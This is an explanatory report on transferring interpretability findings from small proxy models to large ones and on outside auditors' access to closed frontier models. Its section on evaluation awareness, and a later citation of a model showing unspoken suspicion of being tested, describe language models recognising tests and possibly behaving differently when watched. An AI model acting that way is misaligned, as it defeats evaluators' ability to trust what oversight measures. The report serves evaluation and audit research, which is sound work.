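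The general method of solving the task therefore stayed the same across models, the largest about 17 times the size of the smallest, but the conditions were favourable. The models shared their training data and design, and the tasks had to be easy enough for the smallest. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer, may show different trends. Researchers often need a large model for these harder tasks.

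### Where a model distinguishes tests from real use

Safety researchers worry that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. They can study this with a probe, a simple calculation used to detect a concept in the model's activations. The researcher averages one layer's activation vectors for prompts that look like tests, does the same for prompts that look like real use, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction. If the vectors for new test prompts lie further along this direction than those for new real-use prompts, the layer contains information about the difference.

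Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, built such probes for models of 0.27 to 70 billion weights from four families. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They reported that the signal grew with model size, following a power law, and usually peaked in the early to middle layers. They left the Qwen models out of this analysis because those models' results looked anomalous. Qwen's training data may have included some of the test data.

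*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the test on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen. Two checks showed no sign that the models had memorised the questions. The table shows the layer where the probe worked best, as a percentage of the model's depth.

| Model | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33% | 0.71 |
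| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2% | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3% | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 0.69 |

Every model scored above 0.5, so the finding that a probe can separate tests from real use held at every size, though only weakly in the largest Gemma. The power law did not hold within these families. As model size increased, the score rose and fell in Qwen and fell steadily in Gemma.

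The best layer moved even more. Suppose a researcher develops the probe on Qwen 2.5 3B, finds that the 35th of its 36 layers works best, and picks the layer at the same relative depth in the 32B model. That is the 62nd of 64 layers, but the second layer worked best. The code would run and return a believable score, and the researcher might conclude that the larger model is worse at telling a test from real use.

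The best layer is a fragile measure, though, because chance can affect which layer ranks first when several score nearly the same. With 200 test items of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The early peak in Qwen 32B is probably not a fault in Manek's code, because Chaudhary and colleagues also found it at layer 2. But they used the same test items, so the peak could still be due to chance.

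A researcher can avoid depending on the proxy here. One run of the target model produces activations at every layer, so trying the probe on all of them takes little extra work.

### Learning a map between two models

Instead of finding a direction again in the target model, researchers can try to translate the proxy's direction with a learned map.

They give both models the same texts and save the activation vectors at one layer of each. They then look for a matrix W and an offset b that turn the small model's vectors into good predictions of the large model's. If h(x) is the vector for text x, the fitting program tries to make this as small as possible, averaged over all the texts:

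‖W·h_small(x) + b − h_large(x)‖²

Suppose the small model's vectors have two numbers and the large model's have three. The fitted map might double the first number, keep the second, and subtract the second from the original first to get the third. It would then turn (3, 1) into (6, 1, 2), plus the offset.

To translate a steering vector, the researcher multiplies it by W. The offset is unnecessary because a steering vector is usually the difference between two activations, and the offset cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

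(W·h₁ + b) − (W·h₂ + b) = W·(h₁ − h₂)

Fitting the map means minimising a formula that includes the large model's activations, so nobody can fit it without them. To predict each of the 3,584 numbers in a Gemma 2 9B vector from the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma 2 2B vector, the map needs 2,304 weights and an offset. Even with perfectly consistent data, the researcher would therefore need the 9B model's activations for at least 2,305 tokens. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used ten million tokens in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*.

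Fitting a learned map requires the large model's activations, so someone with only a small model can't use one to find a direction in the large model. Researchers who have those activations can often look for the direction in the large model itself. The map is still useful when the large model almost never shows the behaviour they want to study but a smaller one often does. They can then fit the map on ordinary text, find the direction in the small model and translate it to the large one.

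The map can also reach at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, however the researcher fits it, because its input has only 2,304 numbers. If the larger model represents something only in the remaining dimensions, no direction mapped from the smaller model can affect it.

### What the maps preserved

Bello and colleagues tested their map between the 2B and 9B Gemma models. They found a direction in the 2B model that controls whether it refuses harmful requests, translated it with the map, and added it to the 9B model's activations. The translated direction changed the 9B model's refusals about as much as a direction found in the 9B model itself. Translated directions also closely matched the effects of the 9B model's own directions on most of a further set of multiple-choice tasks. They left open whether a model with 100 million weights could steer one with 70 billion.

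Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) had more mixed results with the same pair of Gemma models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They transferred directions meant to make the model reply in another language from one model to the other. The directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for common languages.

They also measured how much the map loses in general. They ran a text through the first part of the small model, used the map to translate the activations, and ran the large model's remaining layers on the result. On the standard measure of prediction error, this combination scored 3.28, worse than either the 9B Gemma alone (2.36) or the small model alone (2.52). Between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the error rose much less, from 2.77 to 3.08.

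Chen and colleagues then tried to carry over a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation vector into a few active features chosen from thousands, from the small model to the large one. The translated autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the large model. But in a pair of small Pythia models, using it as the starting point for further training on the larger model cut the computing needed to reach high accuracy by 30 to 50 per cent.

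In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) cover the widest gap in model size. They studied models that can use outside tools, such as one that sorts job applications, and looked for a direction linked to harmful use of those tools. They translated this direction from a smaller model to a larger one, going from 8B to 70B in Llama 3.1, 9B to 27B in Qwen 3.5 and 8B to 14B in Ministral 3. They fitted each map between models using only harmless inputs.

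Subtracting the translated direction reduced harmful tool use by 35 percentage points in the 70B Llama and by 8 points in the 14B Ministral. Qwen made no harmful calls in the tests used to set the strength, so a reduction could not be tested there. Adding the translated direction had more effect than adding a native direction in one of the large models and less in the other two. Random directions changed the rates by less than 2 points, so the map had carried over information that affects harmful tool use.

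The size of the effect is uncertain because other AI models judged which responses were harmful. For the 70B Llama, the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

Bonás and colleagues also had to choose the layer and the strength separately for each large model. In Llama, a probe identified a layer about four-fifths of the way through the 8B model but almost at the end of the 70B model. They state that the transfer requires access to the larger model.

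All these maps connect models from the same family. Results between families are much weaker, at least in small models. A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, describes a probe that recognises sports news. When transferred from Llama 3.2 1B to the 3B model, the probe was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 98.6 per cent for a probe trained directly on the 3B model. Between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a similar probe was right only 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The post is by one newcomer to the field and tests only one pair of models from different families.

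A linear map may not always be enough, even within a model family. Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear map in 2025 and reported mixed or negative results for simpler ones.

### Reproducing Claude's introspection on Llama

Transfer can also fail between two large models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice a change to their own activations. The researcher adds a steering vector for a concept, such as text in capitals, to the model's activations, explains that someone may have injected a "thought", and asks whether the model detects one. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and correctly linked it to capitals, before its own reply could have given the concept away.

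At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed a strict version of this test in about 20 per cent of trials. To pass, a model had to say that it noticed something, name the concept, do both before its own text could reveal the answer, and stay coherent.

In 2026 an independent researcher tried the strict test on Llama 3.1 405B, injecting two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126 in 400 trials at five strengths. Llama never passed, and it raised no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Weak injections left its replies coherent but without the concept, and strong ones made it repeat the concept in gibberish. Trials at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability to pass comes from the way Anthropic trains Claude, possibly combined with Claude's size.

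But *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) had already reported part of the ability in the same Llama model, using 821 concepts and more than 26,000 trials. At the best injection point, Llama detected an injection in 31.7 per cent of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 12.9 per cent. It gave no false alarms in 50 trials without an injection.

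Several differences in method could explain why one attempt failed and the other partly succeeded, but the choice of layer is the most relevant to anyone who uses a proxy. The researcher chose layer 84 partly because Lindsey had used a similar depth in Claude and partly because it matched the clearest results in pilot runs on smaller models. Lederman and Mahowald tried eight injection points, labelled L20 to L90. Llama did best at L30. Detection was lowest at L70 (4.3 per cent) and correct naming was lowest at L80 (0.7 per cent). Layer 84 is close to L80 if the labels count layers, and to L70 if they are percentages of the depth. The pilot runs may therefore have led the researcher to one of the worst layers in the target model.

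If Llama passes only 0.7 per cent of the time there, the chance of no successes in 400 independent trials is about 6 per cent. If half the replies were gibberish, that chance would rise to about 25 per cent, so a result of zero would be less surprising than it first seems.

Two concepts are also a very small sample. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and split them into two groups by how often the model detected them. The harder group, slightly more than half of the concepts, was detected 8.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 66.1 per cent for the rest. Two concepts picked at random would both fall into the harder group about a quarter of the time. "Love" and "all caps" had worked in Claude, but they may still be hard for Llama to detect.

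The strict test requires the model to name the concept, so it also misses partial successes. Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect that something is wrong without identifying the concept. When Qwen3 235B named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whichever concept was injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent replies, so their percentages are higher than they would be as shares of all trials. If a fifth of the replies were coherent, 12.9 per cent of those would be less than 3 per cent of the total.

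The failed attempt also ran Llama with 8-bit numbers to save memory. This could have disturbed the activations, but nobody has repeated the trials at higher precision to check. The injection strengths in the two studies are comparable only if both scaled their vectors the same way.

These differences make the failed attempt weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability. Lederman and Mahowald's result also calls for some caution, because models under injection sometimes answer yes to absurd questions. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of coherent replies. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes does not fully explain those reports. But most of these checks were on Qwen, so the evidence for Llama is weaker.

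Training seems to matter, though it need not be Anthropic's. Macar and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The version that had only learned to predict text could not tell injections from ordinary trials. The model gained this ability after a later stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The early version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. That version would be a bad proxy for the finished Gemma in this experiment, although the two have the same size and structure.

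Some models may also hold more information about the injection than their replies show. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026), the signal in Qwen 32B and two larger models was stronger in earlier layers and faded in the last ones. The layer where it peaked rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so converting by relative depth would have worked better here than for Manek's probes. A researcher would have had to check the larger models to know this.

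### How far each kind of transfer goes

| What carries over | Sizes compared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | From GPT-2 small to 70B, and from 27B to 405B | Good, if the model can do the task and the researcher searches again for the layer and strength |
| General finding | 160M to 2.8B for circuits, 0.5B to 32B for probes | Good for simple tasks in Pythia; in Qwen and Gemma, the signal remains but its depth changes |
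| Particular heads | 160M to 2.8B | Poor, since they can change even during one model's training |
| Directions, with a learned map | 2B to 9B, and 8B to 70B | Good to mixed within a family, weak between families |

None of this evidence suggests that a neuron, head or direction copied from a proxy will work unchanged in the target model. The evidence best supports reusing procedures, but they still need some trial runs on the target. For the introspection experiment, a first sweep could have tested 20 concepts at eight depths and two strengths, with one trial per combination. Those 320 trials would have been fewer than the 400 the failed attempt used on two concepts at one layer, and they would have included the part of Llama where detection was most common.

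General findings are the hardest to judge because there are few comparisons. Stanley and Totty counted how often synthetic data led to the same conclusion as confidential data. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for proxy models across a broad set of published findings, so a researcher who sees a result in an 8B model cannot say how likely it is to hold at 405B.

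## What could stand in for a closed frontier model

A researcher can scan Llama 3.1 405B on a laptop because Meta has published the model's structure as well as its weights. The developers of closed models such as Gemini and Claude publish neither. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts. An outside auditor who wanted to run the experiment with capital cities on Gemini would also need the names of the modules, the number of layers and the length of the vectors. The auditor has no equivalent of the schema that OpenSAFELY users can read for tables they may not open.

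Developers have commercial reasons to keep the length of a model's vectors secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the sensitive details that outsiders might uncover. In one respect it is harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a single number. If someone tries to add a vector of 768 numbers to one of 16,384, for example, PyTorch prints both lengths in the error message.

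An evaluator may be able to work it out without seeing any activations. A model typically computes its next-token scores by multiplying its last vector, h, by a fixed table of weights, W:

scores = W·h

If h contains d numbers, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects full lists of scores for many prompts can find d by counting how many are linearly independent. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches d. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this kind of reverse engineering. A developer who wants to hide the structure therefore has to restrict detailed scores and error messages as well as the weights.

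Most outside evaluators get too little access for this to matter. They often have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or detailed scores, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Time is short too. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An auditor who lost two days of that week to a wrong module name would have little time left for the experiment.

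### Mock assets in PySyft

The non-profit OpenMined has built PySyft, a code-to-data system in the form of an open-source Python library. Each private asset on a PySyft server has a real version and a mock version that stands in for it. In OpenMined's introduction to the library, *PySyft*, the asset is a breast cancer dataset. A visiting researcher can use the mock data but cannot open the real data.

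OpenMined's tutorials follow a request from Rachel, a researcher, to Owen, who is in charge of the data at a cancer research centre:

1. Rachel writes her analysis and tests it on the mock data.
2. She submits the code with a description of her project, and PySyft lists the request as pending.
3. Owen reads the code and approves or denies the request.
4. If he approves it, the code runs on the real data.
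5. Owen checks that the real result complies with the dataset's privacy policy, and Rachel then receives it.

The asset can also be a model. A mock model takes the same kind of input as the real one and returns the same kind of output, but its answers are made up. It can therefore hide the same sort of mistake as dummy patients. Suppose an auditor sends a model 500 dangerous requests and uses a script to count the replies that contain "can't". The mock always replies "I can't help with that", so the script finds 500 refusals. If the real model's replies use a curly apostrophe and the script searches for a straight one, it will find none, and the auditor may report that the model refuses nothing.

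PySyft's early trials used datasets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with Dailymotion, a French video site. Dailymotion gave outside researchers mock data, reviewed the code they wrote and let it run on real records of what its algorithm had recommended. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, worked with OpenMined on a similar trial with a language model's unpublished training data.

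### The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

The next pilot did involve a model, but a public one. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2 in place of its own unpublished models. The UK AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called, supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of its confidential tests. Each side also provided a mock of what it supplied, so the researcher developed code on a mock of GPT-2, which was itself a stand-in for an Anthropic model.

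Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, which then ran in a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The enclave also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which each side can check before sending its model or its questions. The enclave returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the assets and run the code. Most of the time was therefore spent reaching agreement, which would not necessarily take longer with a larger model. It might take longer if the code were more secret, because the reviewers would have more to argue about.

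In the pilot, the researcher only put questions to GPT-2 and collected its answers, without reading or changing any activations. GPT-2's structure was visible, and Trask and colleagues left the task of hiding it for future work, possibly with NNsight. The pilot also couldn't test how useful a mock is when the real model is secret, because anyone who had trouble with the mock could have downloaded GPT-2.

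Beers and Toner conclude that the basic research problems are solved and that only engineering work remains for larger models. That may be true of tests that send a model questions and read its answers. It seems too optimistic for experiments on a model's internals, since nobody had yet shown how to write one without knowing the model's structure.

### Google's closed model in an enclave

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a closed Google model, a Gemini Flash Lite, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. Evaluators want to keep their questions secret because a developer that has seen them might train on them, even by accident, and the model's score would then mean little.

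*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, drew prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the local context. Both tests used only the model's replies.

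In the procedure they describe, either side can supply a mock for the other to develop against. They treat this as optional when the interface is standard, and they do not report whether the Gemini tests used a mock. An auditor who sends and receives text hardly needs one, because ordinary text generation works much the same on every model. AVERI's staff also judged the replies themselves, so they would have noticed the curly apostrophe, whereas a custodian of patient records could not have let them look at the data.

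Hidden code was a bigger obstacle. Before the enclave runs anything, each side needs to know that the other's code won't copy its secrets out, but that code may itself contain secrets. The proposed solution lets the owner black out parts of the code while a program checks that those parts call only approved functions that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding two tensors. This did not fully work for Google's software for running Gemini, which relied on too many of its own functions. AVERI knew it could not inspect all of the software and accepted the arrangement anyway. An experiment on the model's internals would have to refer to modules inside this kind of code.

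Trask and colleagues' plans include software that runs an evaluator's code alongside the model and masks the model's structure. NNsight can run the code alongside the model but can't mask its structure. To patch Llama, a researcher has to write `model.model.layers[52]`, which requires knowing what the layers are called and that there are more than 52 of them.

| Pilot | Private asset | Stand-in for development | Access to internals |
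|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, 2023 | Records of recommended videos | Mock data | None |
| Anthropic and UK institute, 2024 | None; GPT-2 and the questions were public | Mock model and mock questions | None |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore institute, 2026 | Gemini weights and unpublished prompts | Optional | None |

### Proposals for access to internals

Researchers have been asking for access to more than model outputs for several years. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined what access outside safety researchers need to closed models. Structured access lets researchers work with a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of it. A 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Apollo Research's summary of that paper, *Black-Box Access is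 Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, mentions two ways to protect the weights. Evaluators could run algorithms on a model's internals without being able to copy them, which is code-to-data, or they could work with the weights in a secure room, which resembles a Census research data center.

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) presents NNsight as an interface of the first kind. NDIF's initial mission is to host open models, and hosting closed ones is a long-term aim. To prevent theft, Bau suggests limiting how much data users can download. If a model's weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and the host caps downloads at 5 gigabytes a day across all users, copying the model would take 400 days, and the host would probably notice. Honest users would lose little, since they can do their calculations on the host and download only the results. But the limit wouldn't keep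 the vector length secret, because it fits in a few bytes.

The case for deeper access has grown stronger as models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In 0.8 per cent of cases, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, while tools that read its activations found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5 per cent. Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to have activations, fine-tuning and any other kind of access the company's own evaluators used.

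They also want "steerable endpoints", versions of a model in which the company can suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested. An evaluator could use one without a stand-in, because the company would already have chosen the layer and computed the steering vector, but would have to trust that the company had found the right vector. Apollo and AVERI do not ask for anything to develop code on, though their demand for equal access might include smaller models if the company's own staff debug experiments on them.

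*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, comes closest to offering a schema. It would combine secure hardware with a standard interface that gives auditors measurements from inside a model without giving them the weights. The hardware exists, but the interface has been designed and not yet built. If several developers adopted it, an auditor could write an experiment once and use it with all of them.

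No developer appears to have let outsiders run their own experiments remotely on the internals of a closed frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that evaluators rarely if ever receive model internals. In a 2026 report, Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators do receive weights for work such as probing activations, but that these tend to be the developer's employees or others with close ties to it.

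Developers have begun to offer outsiders access from inside the company. In September 2026 several companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will embed researchers at OpenAI and analyse its models' internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the findings. He also thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

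Embedded researchers need a stand-in less if they can inspect the model when something goes wrong. They might still want one before they arrive, just as some economists wanted the Cornell server while they waited for a place at a research data center. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, and any time it spends there learning how the models are laid out will delay its results.

### Five possible stand-ins

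A developer that accepted remote experiments would have to decide what auditors could use to develop them. Researchers have used versions of all five options below with open models, but nobody seems to have tried any of them for work on a closed model's internals. The ratings are therefore inferences from work with open models.

| Stand-in | Will the code run on the target? | Is the code correct? | Will the result hold? | What it reveals | Upkeep for the developer |
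|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of module names and shapes | Usually | Can't tell | Can't tell | Most of the structure | Low |
| Same structure with random weights | Nearly always | Partly | Can't tell | The structure and how it computes | Low for a toy copy, high at full size |
| Small model of the same family | Usually | Mostly | Sometimes | Much of the family's design | High, unless the company already makes one |
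| Older released model | Only if little has changed | Mostly | Unknown | Nothing new | Very low |
| Open-weight model from elsewhere | Not without changes | Mostly | Least likely | Nothing | None |

A short program can produce the list of names and shapes, and the auditor can then check code with fake tensors. The developer would need to update the list only when the structure changed, not after every round of training. To reveal less, the developer could replace the real names with standard ones, as nnterp does, and let auditors choose layers by relative depth. For example, an auditor would ask for the layer 42 per cent of the way up, and the code would read the vector's length from the result. The host would have to remove sizes from error messages and return only single numbers, such as the gap between "Rome" and "Paris". These restrictions would slow debugging.

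A copy with random weights computes real numbers, so it can also test some of the logic. The two patching tests with a known answer work on it because they don't depend on anything the model has learned. But the copy hasn't learned any capitals, so it can't help the researcher choose a layer.

A full-size random copy needs as much memory as the real model, so few auditors could run one. A toy copy with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers would run on a laptop and keep the real sizes secret. But if the auditor types 64 into the script, it will run on the toy and fail on the real model. The developer could prevent this by supplying two toy copies of different sizes, since code that runs on both probably doesn't depend on either size.

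A toy model still reveals how the parts of the real model fit together, and Google was not willing or able to show AVERI all of that code. The developer could write a simplified version, but someone would have to keep it matched to the real one. The Census Bureau's synthetic and confidential files stopped matching over time, and users' code broke.

Only a small model from the same family combines a similar structure with real answers. It might not be able to do the task, as with the 7B Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. It also has to match the target's stage of training, which made a large difference in the introspection experiments. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators who test a model before release typically work on development checkpoints. A company would therefore have to keep training the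 small model alongside the large one, or let it fall behind. Publishing the small model's weights would also give competitors a working example of the company's methods, and nobody could recall the copies. Hosting the model remotely would avoid releasing copies and reveal less about those methods.

Using an older released model as a stand-in requires almost nothing from the developer. OpenAI, for instance, published GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss-120b in 2025. But outsiders can't tell how much of the old design remains in the current closed models. If the company told them which modules still matched, it would reveal part of the closed models' structure.

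Auditors can already use an open-weight model from another company without asking permission. The best of these are capable enough for most experiments. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Auditors can therefore develop the procedure on a model that can do the task, where they can see every activation and error message. Moving to the closed model will then require the same kinds of changes as moving from GPT-2 to Llama.

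The auditor could use open-weight models and toy copies together, designing the experiment on the open-weight models and fitting the code to the closed model's structure on the toys. The developer would then have to supply only two toys and a list of standard names. The first job on the closed model could run just the two known-answer tests and return only a pass or a fail for each. These results would reveal very little about an approved experiment's target, so the developer could send them back at once, before anyone had to check a real result.
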